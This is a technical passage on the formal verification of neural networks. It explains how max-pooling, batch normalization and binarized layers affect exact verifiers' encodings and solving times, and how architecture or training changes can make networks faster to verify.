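Tjeng and colleagues give each input xᵢ a variable aᵢ that must be 0 or 1, where 1 means that xᵢ is the largest. Let lᵢ and uᵢ be the limits of xᵢ, and let Uᵢ be the highest upper limit among the other inputs. The constraints are:

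- y ≥ xᵢ for every i
- y ≤ xᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ) for every i
- a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ = 1

If aᵢ is 1, the first two constraints force y to equal xᵢ. If aᵢ is 0, the second only requires y to be at most Uᵢ plus the distance from xᵢ to its lower limit, which is always true when another input is the largest. Bunel and colleagues replace Uᵢ with the highest upper limit of all the inputs, which makes the constraint looser for the input that has this limit.

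An input needs no variable if its upper limit is at or below another input's lower limit, because it can never exceed the maximum. Take four ReLU outputs with these ranges:

- x₁ from 0 to 8
- x₂ from 0 to 6
- x₃ from 0 to 4
- x₄ from 0 to 2

All four ranges overlap, so the pool needs four variables. If the verifier could raise the lower bound on x₃ to 3, it could drop x₄. If it could raise the lower bound on x₁ to 6, only x₁ would remain, and the pool would be linear.

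How often a pool stays undecided depends on the image as well as the radius. A ReLU is unstable only if its input range includes zero, but a pool is undecided whenever the ranges of its largest inputs overlap. A pool's inputs come from the same filter at neighbouring positions, where values tend to be similar, so many pools may stay undecided even at small radii.

The verification problem can include a maximum even when the network has no pooling layer. Bunel and colleagues add a max-pooling unit after the output to combine several conditions into one, such as a label outscoring each of its nine rivals. Tjeng and colleagues rule out rival labels in advance with the same rule that drops inputs from a pool.

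### Rewriting a pool as ReLUs

Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, had no support for max-pooling. To run it on networks with pools, Bunel and colleagues replaced each maximum of two inputs with two ReLUs:

max(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂ − l₂, 0) + l₂

The second ReLU is always active because x₂ is never below l₂, so it only carries x₂ forward to the next layer. Finding the maximum of four inputs takes three such comparisons, first x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, then the larger values from each pair. The pool becomes six ReLUs, at most three of them unstable, in two extra layers.

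Suppose a convolutional layer with 16 filters produces 28 × 28 positions per filter. A 2 × 2 pool then leaves 14 · 14 · 16 = 3,136 outputs. The pools need up to 12,544 binary variables in the MILP form, or 18,816 ReLUs in the rewritten form, of which up to 9,408 are unstable. In either case, the ReLUs after the convolution can add as many as 12,544 more binary variables.

The verifier can avoid most of that last group by applying the ReLUs after the max-pool instead of before it, which leaves only 3,136 ReLUs. The result is the same because a ReLU never reverses the order of two values.

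### How loose the relaxations are

Planet replaces the maximum with linear constraints: y ≥ xᵢ for every i, and

y ≤ (x₁ − l₁) + … + (xₖ − lₖ) + the highest lower limit

In the example, all lower limits are 0, so the upper bound is the sum of the inputs. At the centre of the ranges, where the inputs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the bound allows y = 10, although the true maximum is 4.

At the inputs (4, 3, 2, 1), no convex relaxation that treats the four inputs as independent can give an upper bound below 7. Any such relaxation must contain the point with inputs (8, 0, 4, 2) and output 8, and the point with inputs (0, 6, 0, 0) and output 6. Because it is convex, it also contains their midpoint, which has inputs (4, 3, 2, 1) and output 7.

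Linear bound propagation needs a single upper bound and a single lower bound for each pool. Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, introduced a method called Ti-Lin, which gives y ≤ x₁/2 + x₂/3 + 4 here. Its successor MaxLin comes from Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*. If x₁ and x₂ have the two highest upper limits and the pool is undecided, MaxLin's upper bound is

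y ≤ u₂ + (x₁ − l₁)(u₁ − u₂)/(u₁ − l₁)

which is 6 + x₁/4 in the example. Both methods use the input with the highest midpoint as the lower bound, so here y ≥ x₁.

The table gives the highest y that each relaxation allows at three points. The relaxed MILP lets each aᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. The pairwise form uses the triangle relaxation for each unstable ReLU, with limits of 0 to 8 and 0 to 4 for the larger values from the first two comparisons.

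| Upper bound | All inputs at lower limit | Centre | All inputs at upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Best convex relaxation | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| MaxLin | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Ti-Lin | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Relaxed MILP (Tjeng) | 5.5 | 8.2 | 10 |
| Pairwise ReLUs | 5.4 | 8.3 | 11.3 |
| Planet | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Planet's bound is by far the loosest at the centre, but it is exact when all inputs are at their lower limits, where MaxLin's bound is the loosest. A linear program can include several of these bounds, along with the simple limit y ≤ 8. At the centre, the pairwise form is looser than the best relaxation because errors from the first comparisons carry over into the last one, as errors in one layer carry over into the next.

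### Direct support and rewriting

A verifier that splits only on ReLUs is not complete for a network with max-pooling. Even after it has fixed every ReLU, the relaxation of a pool is still loose if more than one input could be the largest. The verifier must also split on which input is largest, split the input region, or rewrite the pools as ReLUs.

| Tool | How it handles max-pooling |
|---|---|
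| Tjeng's MILP verifier | directly, with one 0/1 variable per remaining input |
| Planet | directly, and it can split on which input is largest |
| NNV | directly, with an exact and an approximate algorithm |
| Marabou | accepts ReLU networks with max-pooling |
| α,β-CROWN | directly, with linear bounds; it can also branch on functions other than ReLU |
| Reluplex | only after rewriting into pairwise maxima |
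| CAPM (incomplete) | rewrites each pool as a chain of ReLUs |

The exact algorithm in NNV, the tool used in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, finds which inputs to each pool could be the largest. If there is more than one, it creates a separate case for each, constraining that input to be the largest. The number of cases can multiply from pool to pool, as it can with unstable ReLUs.

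### Times on networks with max-pooling

Exact verifiers could handle small networks with max-pooling by 2020. On the vehicle collision networks described earlier, a MILP solver that minimised the network's output solved the whole set correctly. Versions that only searched for a feasible counterexample sometimes returned false counterexamples. Bunel and colleagues attribute these errors to the large constants in the encoding.

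The largest network with max-pooling in the verification competition is VGG16, a classifier for ImageNet photographs. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed it to test verifiers on larger networks. It has 13.6 million neurons, almost 50 times as many as the large CIFAR-100 residual network. But some of its properties are very narrow, allowing few input values to change. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports that this number ranges from 1 to 95,000.

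*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists the times of four verifiers on the 18 problems, all of which turned out to be true properties:

| Verifier (2024) | Proved, of 18 | Fastest proof (s) | Slowest proof (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 18 | 16.5 | 1,092 |
| nnenum | 13 | 29.0 | 328 |
| PyRAT | 10 | 96.2 | 109 |
| NeuralSAT | 7 | 46.5 | 47.1 |

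α,β-CROWN proved twelve of the properties in 16.5 to 17.5 seconds each. Such similar times suggest that it spent them mainly on loading the network and computing bounds, with little or no search. Four others took more than 1,000 seconds. Max-pooling may have contributed to this, but the network is also deep and very large, and the benchmark has no version without pooling to compare it with. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when α,β-CROWN entered every benchmark in the competition, as Ladner and colleagues report.

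Exact search did less well on much smaller networks. In *CAPM*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested α,β-CROWN on digit classifiers with max-pooling, the smallest of which has 9,538 parameters. When the verifier had to branch, it needed more than 13 GB of GPU memory or more than five minutes per image, so they counted every such image as not verified. By this count, α,β-CROWN verified none of the images on the largest network in this test, while CAPM verified 95%.

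That comparison does not include the search that makes α,β-CROWN exact. To enable branching, Bai and colleagues also had to switch the tool's convolutions to a matrix mode, which may account for part of the memory use. Branching on pools still appears to have been impractical in that version of the tool, at least with those settings.

### Better relaxations since 2024

CAPM applies the triangle relaxation to a chain of ReLUs. It starts with M = 0, because the inputs are ReLU outputs and cannot be negative. For each input in turn, it replaces M with M + max(xᵢ − M, 0). To save time, it bounds xᵢ − M from the separate ranges of xᵢ and M instead of propagating bounds back through the network at every step. In the example, the chain's upper bound at the centre is 8.2, compared with 8.3 from pairwise comparisons.

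On a small CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.0024, CAPM proved 87.5% of the correctly classified images robust, compared with 25% for DeepPoly and 26% for PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons together. On a large digit classifier at a radius of 0.01, CAPM was faster but less precise. It proved 73% in an average of 338 seconds per image, while DeepPoly proved 86% in 1,493 seconds and PRIMA 86% in 5,560 seconds.

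The tests of MaxLin isolate the effect of the pooling relaxation better. Xiao and colleagues changed only the linear bounds for max-pooling and kept the network, the ReLU bounds and the rest of the verifier the same. They searched for the largest radius each version could prove and averaged the radii over ten images. CNN-Cert in the table is an older set of bounds.

| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
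|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers | 0.0129 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 |
| Digits, 8 layers | 0.0085 | 0.0122 | 0.0167 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00115 | 0.00146 | 0.00169 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 0.00056 | 0.00070 | 0.00085 |

On the first network, the provable radius was more than twice as large with MaxLin as with CNN-Cert, and MaxLin took no longer to run. Much of the looseness in the bounds for these networks therefore came from the max-pooling layers.

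Xiao and colleagues argue that MaxLin outperforms Ti-Lin because its upper bound encloses a smaller volume when a pool follows a ReLU. But their proof drops the bound's constant term at one step. With that term included, the two upper bounds enclose the same volume, just as both give 7 at the centre in the example. A likelier reason is that MaxLin's upper bound never exceeds the highest upper limit of the inputs, whereas Ti-Lin's can, as in the last column of the earlier table.

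These are all incomplete methods. Their tighter bounds should also shorten an exact verifier's search, but no one seems to have measured this for max-pooling. In the closest test, on a CIFAR-10 network with max-pooling and at radii from 0.0007 to 0.0011, MaxLin was up to 96.5 times as fast as α,β-CROWN and up to 14.1 times as fast as MN-BaB. Its certified accuracy was up to 9.1% higher than either tool's. Since both are exact verifiers, MaxLin's lead in accuracy must come from time limits or from how the two tools handled pools in 2024.

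### Average pooling and larger strides

Average pooling outputs the mean of the window instead of the largest value. As Tjeng and colleagues note, this is linear, so it needs no 0/1 variables and linear bounds pass through it exactly. A convolution with a stride of 2 needs no pooling layer and has a quarter as many neurons as one with a stride of 1.

The table shows the number of 0/1 variables for the layer described earlier, which has 16 filters with 14 × 14 outputs each. These numbers are upper limits, reached when every ReLU is unstable and every pool is undecided.

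| Design | For ReLUs | For pools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, ReLU, max-pooling | 12,544 | 12,544 | 25,088 |
| Convolution, max-pooling, ReLU | 3,136 | 12,544 | 15,680 |
| Convolution, ReLU, average pooling | 12,544 | 0 | 12,544 |
| Convolution with stride 2, ReLU | 3,136 | 0 | 3,136 |

The design with max-pooling after the ReLUs has up to eight times as many variables as the one with a stride of 2. It does not necessarily take eight times as long to verify, because bounds may settle many of the ReLUs and pools in advance.

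*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes a benchmark with two digit classifiers, one using average pooling and the other max-pooling. The average-pooling network had radii of 0.02 and 0.04 and a five-minute limit, while the max-pooling network had a radius of 0.004 and a seven-minute limit. The proposers may have expected max-pooling to be harder to verify, but times at such different radii cannot show whether it is.

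Pooling is also rare in the networks that researchers use to compare verifiers. Bai and colleagues had to add max-pooling layers to common benchmark networks themselves, and the ERAN collection has only one CIFAR-10 network with max-pooling.

Replacing max-pooling with average pooling may reduce accuracy only slightly on simple tasks. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Convolutional Neural Network Predictions* (2020) trained the same networks with each type of pooling to run them on encrypted data, not to verify them. After 100 passes through the training data, max-pooling reached 99.1% accuracy on handwritten digits and average pooling reached 99.0%. On CIFAR-10, they reached 74% and 73%. The CIFAR-10 gap was much larger after ten passes, at 72% against 65%, so a network with average pooling may need longer training to reach similar accuracy.

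## How does batch normalization change the cost?

Batch normalization on its own adds almost no time to exact verification. In a trained network it only rescales and shifts each neuron's input, so a verifier can merge it into the layer before it without adding any 0/1 variables. But it also changes the weights that training finds, and therefore the number of unstable neurons. The effect of this on verification time is unknown, because no one seems to have timed an exact verifier on ReLU networks trained with and without batch normalization.

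### During training and afterwards

Batch normalization usually sits between a linear layer and its ReLUs. During training, the network processes images in batches, often of 128 or 256. For each neuron, the normalization step computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the input z over the batch, then replaces z with

y = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

The scale γ and the shift β are learned along with the weights. In a convolutional layer, all neurons in a channel normally share the same mean, variance, scale and shift.

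During training, the output for one image depends on the other images in its batch. A verifier works on the finished network, which instead uses fixed values of μ and σ estimated during training. The learned scale and shift are also constants by then, so y is a linear function of z.

### Folding the normalization into the weights

Substituting z = w·x + b into the formula gives

y = (γ/σ)w·x + γ(b − μ)/σ + β

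A linear layer followed by batch normalization with fixed μ and σ can be folded into a single linear layer with weights (γ/σ)w and bias γ(b − μ)/σ + β. The first neuron from the earlier example computes z = x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Adding a normalization step with μ = 1, σ = 2, γ = 3 and β = 0.5 gives folded weights of 1.5 and 1.5 and a bias of 3 · (0 − 1)/2 + 0.5 = −1.

| | Normalization as a separate step | Folded into the weights |
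|---|---|---|
| Formula | z = x₁ + x₂, then y = 3(z − 1)/2 + 0.5 | y = 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1 |
| Value at (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Range of y | −4 to 2 | −4 to 2 |
| Unstable neurons | 1 | 1 |
| 0/1 variables | 1 | 1 |

Folding leaves the ReLU's input unchanged, so it cannot change whether the neuron is stable. Even interval bounds stay the same, because each y depends on only one z, which leaves no terms to cancel.

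A verifier can also keep the normalization as a separate step. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, write it as one linear equation per neuron. In bound propagation, the step only rescales the columns of the coefficient matrix and adds a shift, so it takes about as little computation as propagating bounds through the ReLUs. *NeVer 2.0* (2020) and *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) cover ReLU networks with a normalization step after every linear step.

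In some residual networks, batch normalization comes after the sum of the two paths, and the next skip connection uses the sum before normalization. Folding the normalization into the preceding layer would then give the skip connection the wrong values. The normalization is still linear when left as a separate step, so it needs no 0/1 variables.

### Moving the switching point

Although folding changes nothing, a layer with normalization can have more or fewer unstable neurons than the same layer without it. If γ is positive, the ReLU switches on at

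z = μ − σβ/γ

instead of at z = 0. In the example, the switching point is 2/3, which lies inside the range of z from −2 to 2. With β = 5 it would be −7/3, and the neuron would always be on. A negative γ reverses the on and off sides.

At the start of training, γ is usually 1 and β is 0, so the neuron switches on when its input rises above its average. For many neurons, this threshold makes the neuron unstable on more images than any other threshold would. Suppose a neuron's normalized values follow a normal distribution across images, and the perturbation moves each value by at most 0.1. The neuron is then unstable on the 8.0% of images whose values lie within 0.1 of zero. If training lowers β to −2, the value is that close to zero on only 1.1% of images, and the neuron is off on nearly all the others.

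Without normalization, a neuron's average is usually not zero, because it comes from a weighted sum of pixel values or ReLU outputs, which are never negative. Batch normalization removes this offset, so it should make more neurons unstable at first. Training can then undo the effect by changing β or the weights.

### Neuron states after interval training

Shi and colleagues studied batch normalization in networks trained with interval bounds. This training favours neurons that are always off, because they output exactly 0 and pass no interval width to the next layer, whereas a neuron that is always on passes on its whole range. Training can therefore lower the loss just by switching neurons off for good, which leaves the network with less capacity to classify images.

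Batch normalization makes it harder for a neuron to stay off for every image in a batch. When the shift β is 0, the neuron's normalized values average zero over the batch, so at least one image switches it on unless all the values are equal. Only a negative β can turn the neuron off for every image. Shi and colleagues computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ from unperturbed images and used them to normalize both the lower and upper bounds of each interval.

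The two parts of normalization were tested separately on CNN-7, a convolutional network with six hidden layers, using CIFAR-10 and a radius of 8/255. The unstable share below is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Subtract μ | Divide by σ | Always on (%) | Always off (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 7.37 | 90.57 | 2.06 |
| yes | no | 13.48 | 84.73 | 1.79 |
| no | yes | 16.94 | 80.40 | 2.66 |
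| yes | yes | 21.30 | 75.90 | 2.80 |

Full normalization almost tripled the share of neurons that are always on. The unstable share rose by about a third, or 0.74 percentage points, but this increase is uncertain because the four shares used to calculate it have standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.40 points. Subtracting the mean alone gave the lowest unstable share, so the calculation for the start of training does not predict the result after training. All four networks also seem to have used the paper's other changes to training, one of which rewards a balance between on and off neurons.

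An exact verifier does not need to split stable neurons of either kind, so a better balance does not by itself lengthen the search. But it can make each subproblem larger, because the verifier can simply delete a neuron only if it is always off. In a network with 100,000 ReLUs, deleting those neurons would leave about 9,400 without batch normalization and 24,100 with it, based on the shares in the table.

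These numbers may not carry over to other kinds of training. Tjeng and colleagues verified two networks that classify digits and have the same architecture. In the one with certified training, 65% of the ReLUs were always off, compared with only 18% in the one with adversarial training. When few ReLUs are always off, normalization has less imbalance to correct. Counts of unstable neurons in ordinarily trained networks with and without normalization would be more informative, but none seem to be available.

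### Certified accuracy and solving time

Batch normalization clearly helped interval training produce networks with higher certified accuracy. In a separate test without the other changes to training, Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 for 160 passes through the data:

| Batch normalization | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Correct but not certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.92 | 30.57 | 12.35 |
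| After convolutional layers | 42.79 | 30.79 | 12.00 |
| After every hidden layer | 46.20 | 32.99 | 13.21 |

Nearly all the gain came from adding normalization to the single dense hidden layer. With a shorter schedule of 70 passes, normalizing only the convolutional layers lowered certified accuracy from 29.82% to 28.88%. Normalization also raised certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP, a training method that uses linear bounds as well as intervals, from 31.98% to 33.07% in one version and from 23.89% to 31.2% in another.

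These tests certified images using interval bounds, without any search, so they don't measure solving time. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows why higher certified accuracy may not reduce an exact verifier's work. The verifier can settle the certified images almost immediately, and it spends most of its search time on images that the network classifies correctly but interval bounds cannot certify. Full normalization slightly increased the number of such images, from 1,235 to 1,321 per 10,000. Tighter bounds would settle some of these without a search, and the rest could be easier or harder than before.

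The number of unstable neurons is a more direct guide to how much searching verification requires. *CTBENCH* (2024) uses it as the main measure of how difficult a network is to certify. Training alone can change this number a great deal. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, a digit classifier trained with a penalty on unstable neurons had 16% as many as the same network trained without it. In tests in 2018, the penalty made verification 65 times faster and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

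So a change in training that affects stability can greatly change solving time. But that experiment did not vary batch normalization, and the increase in unstable neurons that Shi and colleagues' figures suggest is far smaller.

### Integer thresholds in binarized networks

In a binarized network, the weights and the outputs of hidden neurons are all −1 or 1. Each hidden layer consists of a linear step, batch normalization and a sign function, which outputs 1 if its input is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. The sign function discards the size of the normalized value, so only the point at which the output switches between −1 and 1 matters.

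Let a be a neuron's weights. Its output is 1 when

γ(a·x + b − μ)/σ + β ≥ 0

If γ is positive, dividing by γ/σ and rearranging gives

a·x ≥ μ − b − σβ/γ

The left side is a sum of terms that are each −1 or 1, so it is an integer. Rounding the right side up to an integer C therefore doesn't change when the inequality holds, and C replaces the five constants b, μ, σ, γ and β. If γ is negative, the inequality reverses and the right side is rounded down. If γ is 0, the output is always the sign of β.

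An example from Narodytska and colleagues has two inputs, weights 1 and −1, b = −0.5, μ = −0.1, σ = 2, γ = 0.12 and β = 0.1. The right side is −0.1 + 0.5 − 2 · 0.1/0.12 ≈ −1.27, so C = −1:

| x₁ | x₂ | a·x | Normalized value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.076 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.196 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −0.044 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.076 | 1 |

The output is 1 exactly when a·x is at least −1. Small changes in μ or β have no effect unless they move the threshold past a possible value of a·x.

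The output layer must be handled separately because no sign function follows it. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, also normalize the class scores, but they use the same scale for every class, so comparing two scores still means comparing an integer with a threshold. Separate scales would bring real-valued weights into the comparison. The shared scale did not hurt accuracy on a small CIFAR-10 network (55.22%, against 54.74% with separate scales), but removing normalization from the output layer lowered it to 52.04%.

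### From a threshold to a SAT formula

Integer thresholds make it possible to describe the whole network as a formula of true and false variables and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy such a formula. Say that an input matches if it equals its weight. With n inputs, a·x is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, or 2 · matches − n. The condition a·x ≥ C therefore means that at least

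D = ⌈(C + n)/2⌉

inputs match, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, D = ⌈(−1 + 2)/2⌉ = 1, so the neuron computes "x₁ is 1 or x₂ is −1".

SAT solvers usually have no built-in way to count, so Narodytska and colleagues add variables that do the counting. The variable r(i, j) is true if at least j of the first i inputs match. This happens if j of the first i − 1 inputs already match, or if j − 1 of them match and input i does too. The neuron's output is r(n, D). The counter needs about n·D variables, so the normalization constants affect the size of the formula. For a neuron with 100 inputs:

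| Threshold C | Matches needed, D | Extra variables |
|---|---|---|
| −90 | 5 | 500 |
| −50 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

When the threshold is above 50, counting mismatches takes less work than counting matches, so thresholds near the middle take the most work. Batch normalization can put a threshold there, because when β is 0, the neuron switches at the average number of matches in the training data, which may well be close to half the number of inputs.

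The formulas get large quickly. For networks with 500 hidden neurons in four layers, Narodytska and colleagues report an average of 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) identifies another difficulty: a solver often cannot deduce anything from a count until it knows many of the inputs. For a neuron with 100 inputs, five matches are enough to settle the output when D = 5, but the solver needs to know at least 50 inputs when D = 50.

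Jia and Rinard come closest to measuring how normalization constants affect solving time. Their solver handles counting constraints directly, without extra variables. In their 2020 tests on a digit classifier, a training penalty that reduced the average threshold from 148.3 to 2.7 cut the mean solving time from about 41 minutes to 5 milliseconds. Both networks used batch normalization, and the penalty also changed the weights and lowered accuracy from 98.88% to 96.26%, so the speedup cannot be attributed to the normalization constants alone.

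## Can an architecture be chosen so that verification runs faster?

An architecture can be chosen to make verification faster if the designer is free to retrain the network. Removing layers made verification of one steering network up to nine times faster, and changing the activation function has given a similar speedup. But training methods that keep the same architecture have achieved about as much, sometimes with almost no loss of accuracy. All of these methods produce a new network, so a proof about it does not apply to the original.

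### Removing layers

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents R4V, a tool that simplifies a trained network. The developer lists the layers to drop or shrink, and R4V adjusts the remaining layers so that their sizes fit together. It then trains the smaller network by distillation to imitate the original.

Shriver and colleagues tried this on DAVE-2, the steering network that GDVB later used as a starting point. Each of ten properties required the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the recorded one when no pixel changed by more than 2 brightness steps. On the original network, the verifier Neurify took an average of 5.6 hours per property in 2019 and could not decide any of them. They then searched for a smaller network on which Neurify could decide each property in under three hours, and required its mean squared error relative to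 the original to be below 0.01.

| Layers removed | Hidden layers left | Neurons | Error relative to original | Properties settled, of 10 | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 82,669 | 0 | 0 | |
| Last two convolutional | 7 | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 | not given |
| First two dense | 7 | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Last three convolutional | 6 | 74,045 | 0.008 | 10 | 6.3 |
| Last four convolutional | 5 | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 | 9.4 |
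| All but the last dense | 1 | 11 | 0.062 | 10 | seconds per property |

The speedups understate the benefit, because verification of the original network ran for 5.6 hours per property without reaching an answer. They are also rough, since the paper reports a speedup of 6.3 for one network but elsewhere gives its time as 5,000 seconds per property, which would be a speedup of about four.

Neither the number of neurons nor the number of weights explains the results. Removing two dense layers took away only 1.5% of the neurons, yet Neurify could then settle every property. Removing two convolutional layers took away almost four times as many neurons, but Neurify still could not settle four properties. The network with a single convolutional layer was the fastest to verify of those with an acceptable error, even though it has about 64 million weights and the original has about 2 million. It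 has so many because its first dense layer takes all 55,296 outputs of the convolutional layer as input.

Depth fits the results better, since the speedup grew as the number of hidden layers fell from nine to five. This pattern would follow if bounds loosen from layer to layer. But each design also had new weights, which may have changed the margins and the number of unstable neurons.

The smallest network shows how removing too much can make verification look easy. Its error of 0.062 matches that of two other heavily reduced versions, one with 161 neurons and one with only dense layers. Such different networks might share an error because they all learned to output nearly the same angle for every image, which would make them easy to verify but useless for steering.

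Refactoring was less successful on DroNet, a residual network for drones with more than 475,000 neurons. In 2019, the verifier Planet could not settle any of 20 properties, with a limit of 24 hours for each. Shriver and colleagues removed the first convolutional layer, the max-pooling layer and two of the three residual blocks, and reduced the input image from 200 × 200 pixels to 10 × 10. Planet then settled three of the 20. No one seems to have timed a newer verifier on these refactored networks.

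Finding a good design also takes computing time. Distillation took about 11 hours per network, so training 16 candidates one after another would take 176 hours. Neurify ran for about 56 hours on the ten undecided properties of the original network. Shriver and colleagues expect short trial runs could reduce most of the training to minutes, because a developer can discard poor designs early.

### What the proof covers

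The relative error in the table is an average over images, so it does not limit how far the two networks can differ at any one input. A proof for the refactored network therefore holds only for that network, and the car has to run it for the proof to apply. To extend the proof to the original network, a verifier would have to show that the two outputs stay close over the whole input region, which requires analysing the original network too.

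*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* raises the same objection to methods that retrain a network or replace some of its activation functions to make more neurons stable. Its solver leaves the network unchanged and looks for neurons that become stable during the search. A neuron that is unstable over the whole input region may become stable once the verifier has fixed the states of a few others.

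The objection matters most when someone else has already trained and approved the network. A designer who has not yet chosen a network loses nothing by proving properties of the new one, as long as it is accurate enough.

### Replacing ReLU with parametric ReLU

A parametric ReLU outputs its input z when z is positive and a·z when z is negative. Training sets the slope a. The neuron is an ordinary ReLU when a = 0 and linear when a = 1.

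A slope between 0 and 1 makes the relaxation tighter. For an unstable neuron with bounds l and u, the upper edge of the relaxation now runs from (l, a·l) to (u, u). Its largest distance from the true output is still at z = 0, where it equals

(1 − a) · (−ul)/(u − l)

This gap is 1 − a times that of an ordinary ReLU. In the small network from the first section, both hidden neurons have bounds of −2 and 2. If both use slope a, the relaxation gives a lower bound of a − 0.5 on the margin, while the true minimum stays at 0.5. The bound is −0.5 when a = 0, so the verifier has to branch, but it rises to 0.1 when a = 0.6, which proves the property without branching.

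The neuron still has two linear pieces, so it remains unstable and a verifier may still have to split it. But if the verifier doesn't split it, the neuron loosens the bounds less. However, the network becomes less flexible, because neurons with slopes near 1 are almost linear and a network of linear neurons can only compute a linear function.

In *Verification-friendly Networks*, Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio (2023) trained networks with this activation. They added a penalty that encourages a smaller relaxation error in the neurons, according to their research group, SAIL (2023). With one verifier based on symbolic interval propagation, a form of linear bound propagation, the verification overhead fell by about a factor of ten. The number of timeouts fell by 30% to 100%, and accuracy did not fall.

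These figures come from a single verifier, and other tools may benefit less. SAIL leaves a comparison with certified training to future work, so it is unclear whether parametric ReLUs would still help a network that already has tight bounds.

### Rewarding weights with the same sign

In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues propose a general method: identify a property of networks that makes a given verifier faster, then add a term to the training loss that rewards that property. Developers can change the weight of that term to adjust the trade-off between verification speed and accuracy.

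For verifiers that use interval bounds, they chose the property that all weights in a layer have the same sign. They prove that interval bounds are then exact in a linear network, because nothing can cancel. Their example has two inputs between −0.01 and 0.01:

- the first layer computes s = x₁ + x₂ and t = 3x₁ + 3x₂
- the next neuron computes 5s − 3t, which equals −4(x₁ + x₂)

The true range of this neuron is −0.08 to 0.08, but interval bounds give −0.28 to 0.28. Changing the weight from −3 to 3 makes the neuron compute 14(x₁ + x₂), whose true range is also −0.28 to 0.28. This makes the bounds exact only by widening the true range. The computed range, which a proof depends on, stays the same.

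Same-sign weights can still speed up verification of a network with ReLUs. If all weights are positive, every hidden neuron is lowest when all inputs are lowest and highest when all inputs are highest. Interval bounds match both values exactly, so no stable neuron is mistaken for an unstable one. The margin is one class score minus another, so branching may still be necessary.

The added loss penalises negative weights nine times as heavily as positive ones, but it penalises both, so it also shrinks the weights. Smaller weights narrow the computed ranges. Lin and colleagues compared their networks with ones trained without any penalty on weights, so an ordinary penalty on large weights might have produced part of the gain.

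The experiments used dense digit classifiers and measured the share of images that *Fast and Complete*, the bound-propagation verifier from 2020, settled within 60 seconds. On the networks with two hidden layers of 50 or 200 neurons, this share rose as high as 90%. A light penalty raised it substantially with a small loss of accuracy. Accuracy dropped more on the network with five layers of 200 neurons. When that network was also trained with interval bounds, only a narrow range of penalties worked, and stronger ones gave very different results from one training run to the next.

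The deepest network was the hardest to adapt. Lin and colleagues chose a different radius for each network (20/255 for the smallest, 15/255 for the wider one and 8/255 for the deepest), so the test does not show how much harder the deepest one was to verify. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the penalty also increased the share of settled images but lowered accuracy somewhat.

### Binarized networks that suit a SAT solver

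The largest reported gain from redesign is on binarized networks. In 2020, Narodytska and colleagues started from a binarized network with four hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. It was at least three times as large as those in the earlier studies they compare it with. The SAT solver could not verify it, mostly because the formula needed too much memory.

They allowed weights to be 0 as well as −1 or 1, and set all small weights to 0 during training. They then added a penalty on unstable neurons, which here means neurons whose output can be either −1 or 1 within the input region.

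Zero weights help because they shrink the counters described earlier, which need about n·D variables each. A neuron with 100 inputs and D = 50 needs about 5,000 variables. If only five of its weights are non-zero and the threshold is again about half the number of non-zero weights, D is 3 and the counter needs about 15 variables. A stable neuron needs no counter because its output is known.

| Network | Digits: accuracy (%) | Non-zero weights and other parameters | Fashion items: accuracy (%) | Digits on a background: accuracy (%) |
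|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.5 | 623,000 | 82.1 | 74.3 |
| With zeros | 96.4 | 32,000 | 84.1 | 78.2 |
| With zeros and stability penalty | 95.9 | 32,000 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| With zeros and sparsity penalty | 96.0 | 20,000 | 83.7 | 78.4 |
| With zeros and both penalties | 95.2 | 20,000 | 82.9 | 80.0 |

On the first digit task, setting parameters to zero eliminated 95% of them and lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy rose on the other two tasks. The solver then settled at least 95% of the problems within 100 seconds in all but one setting. The stability penalty made the solver another three to six times faster.

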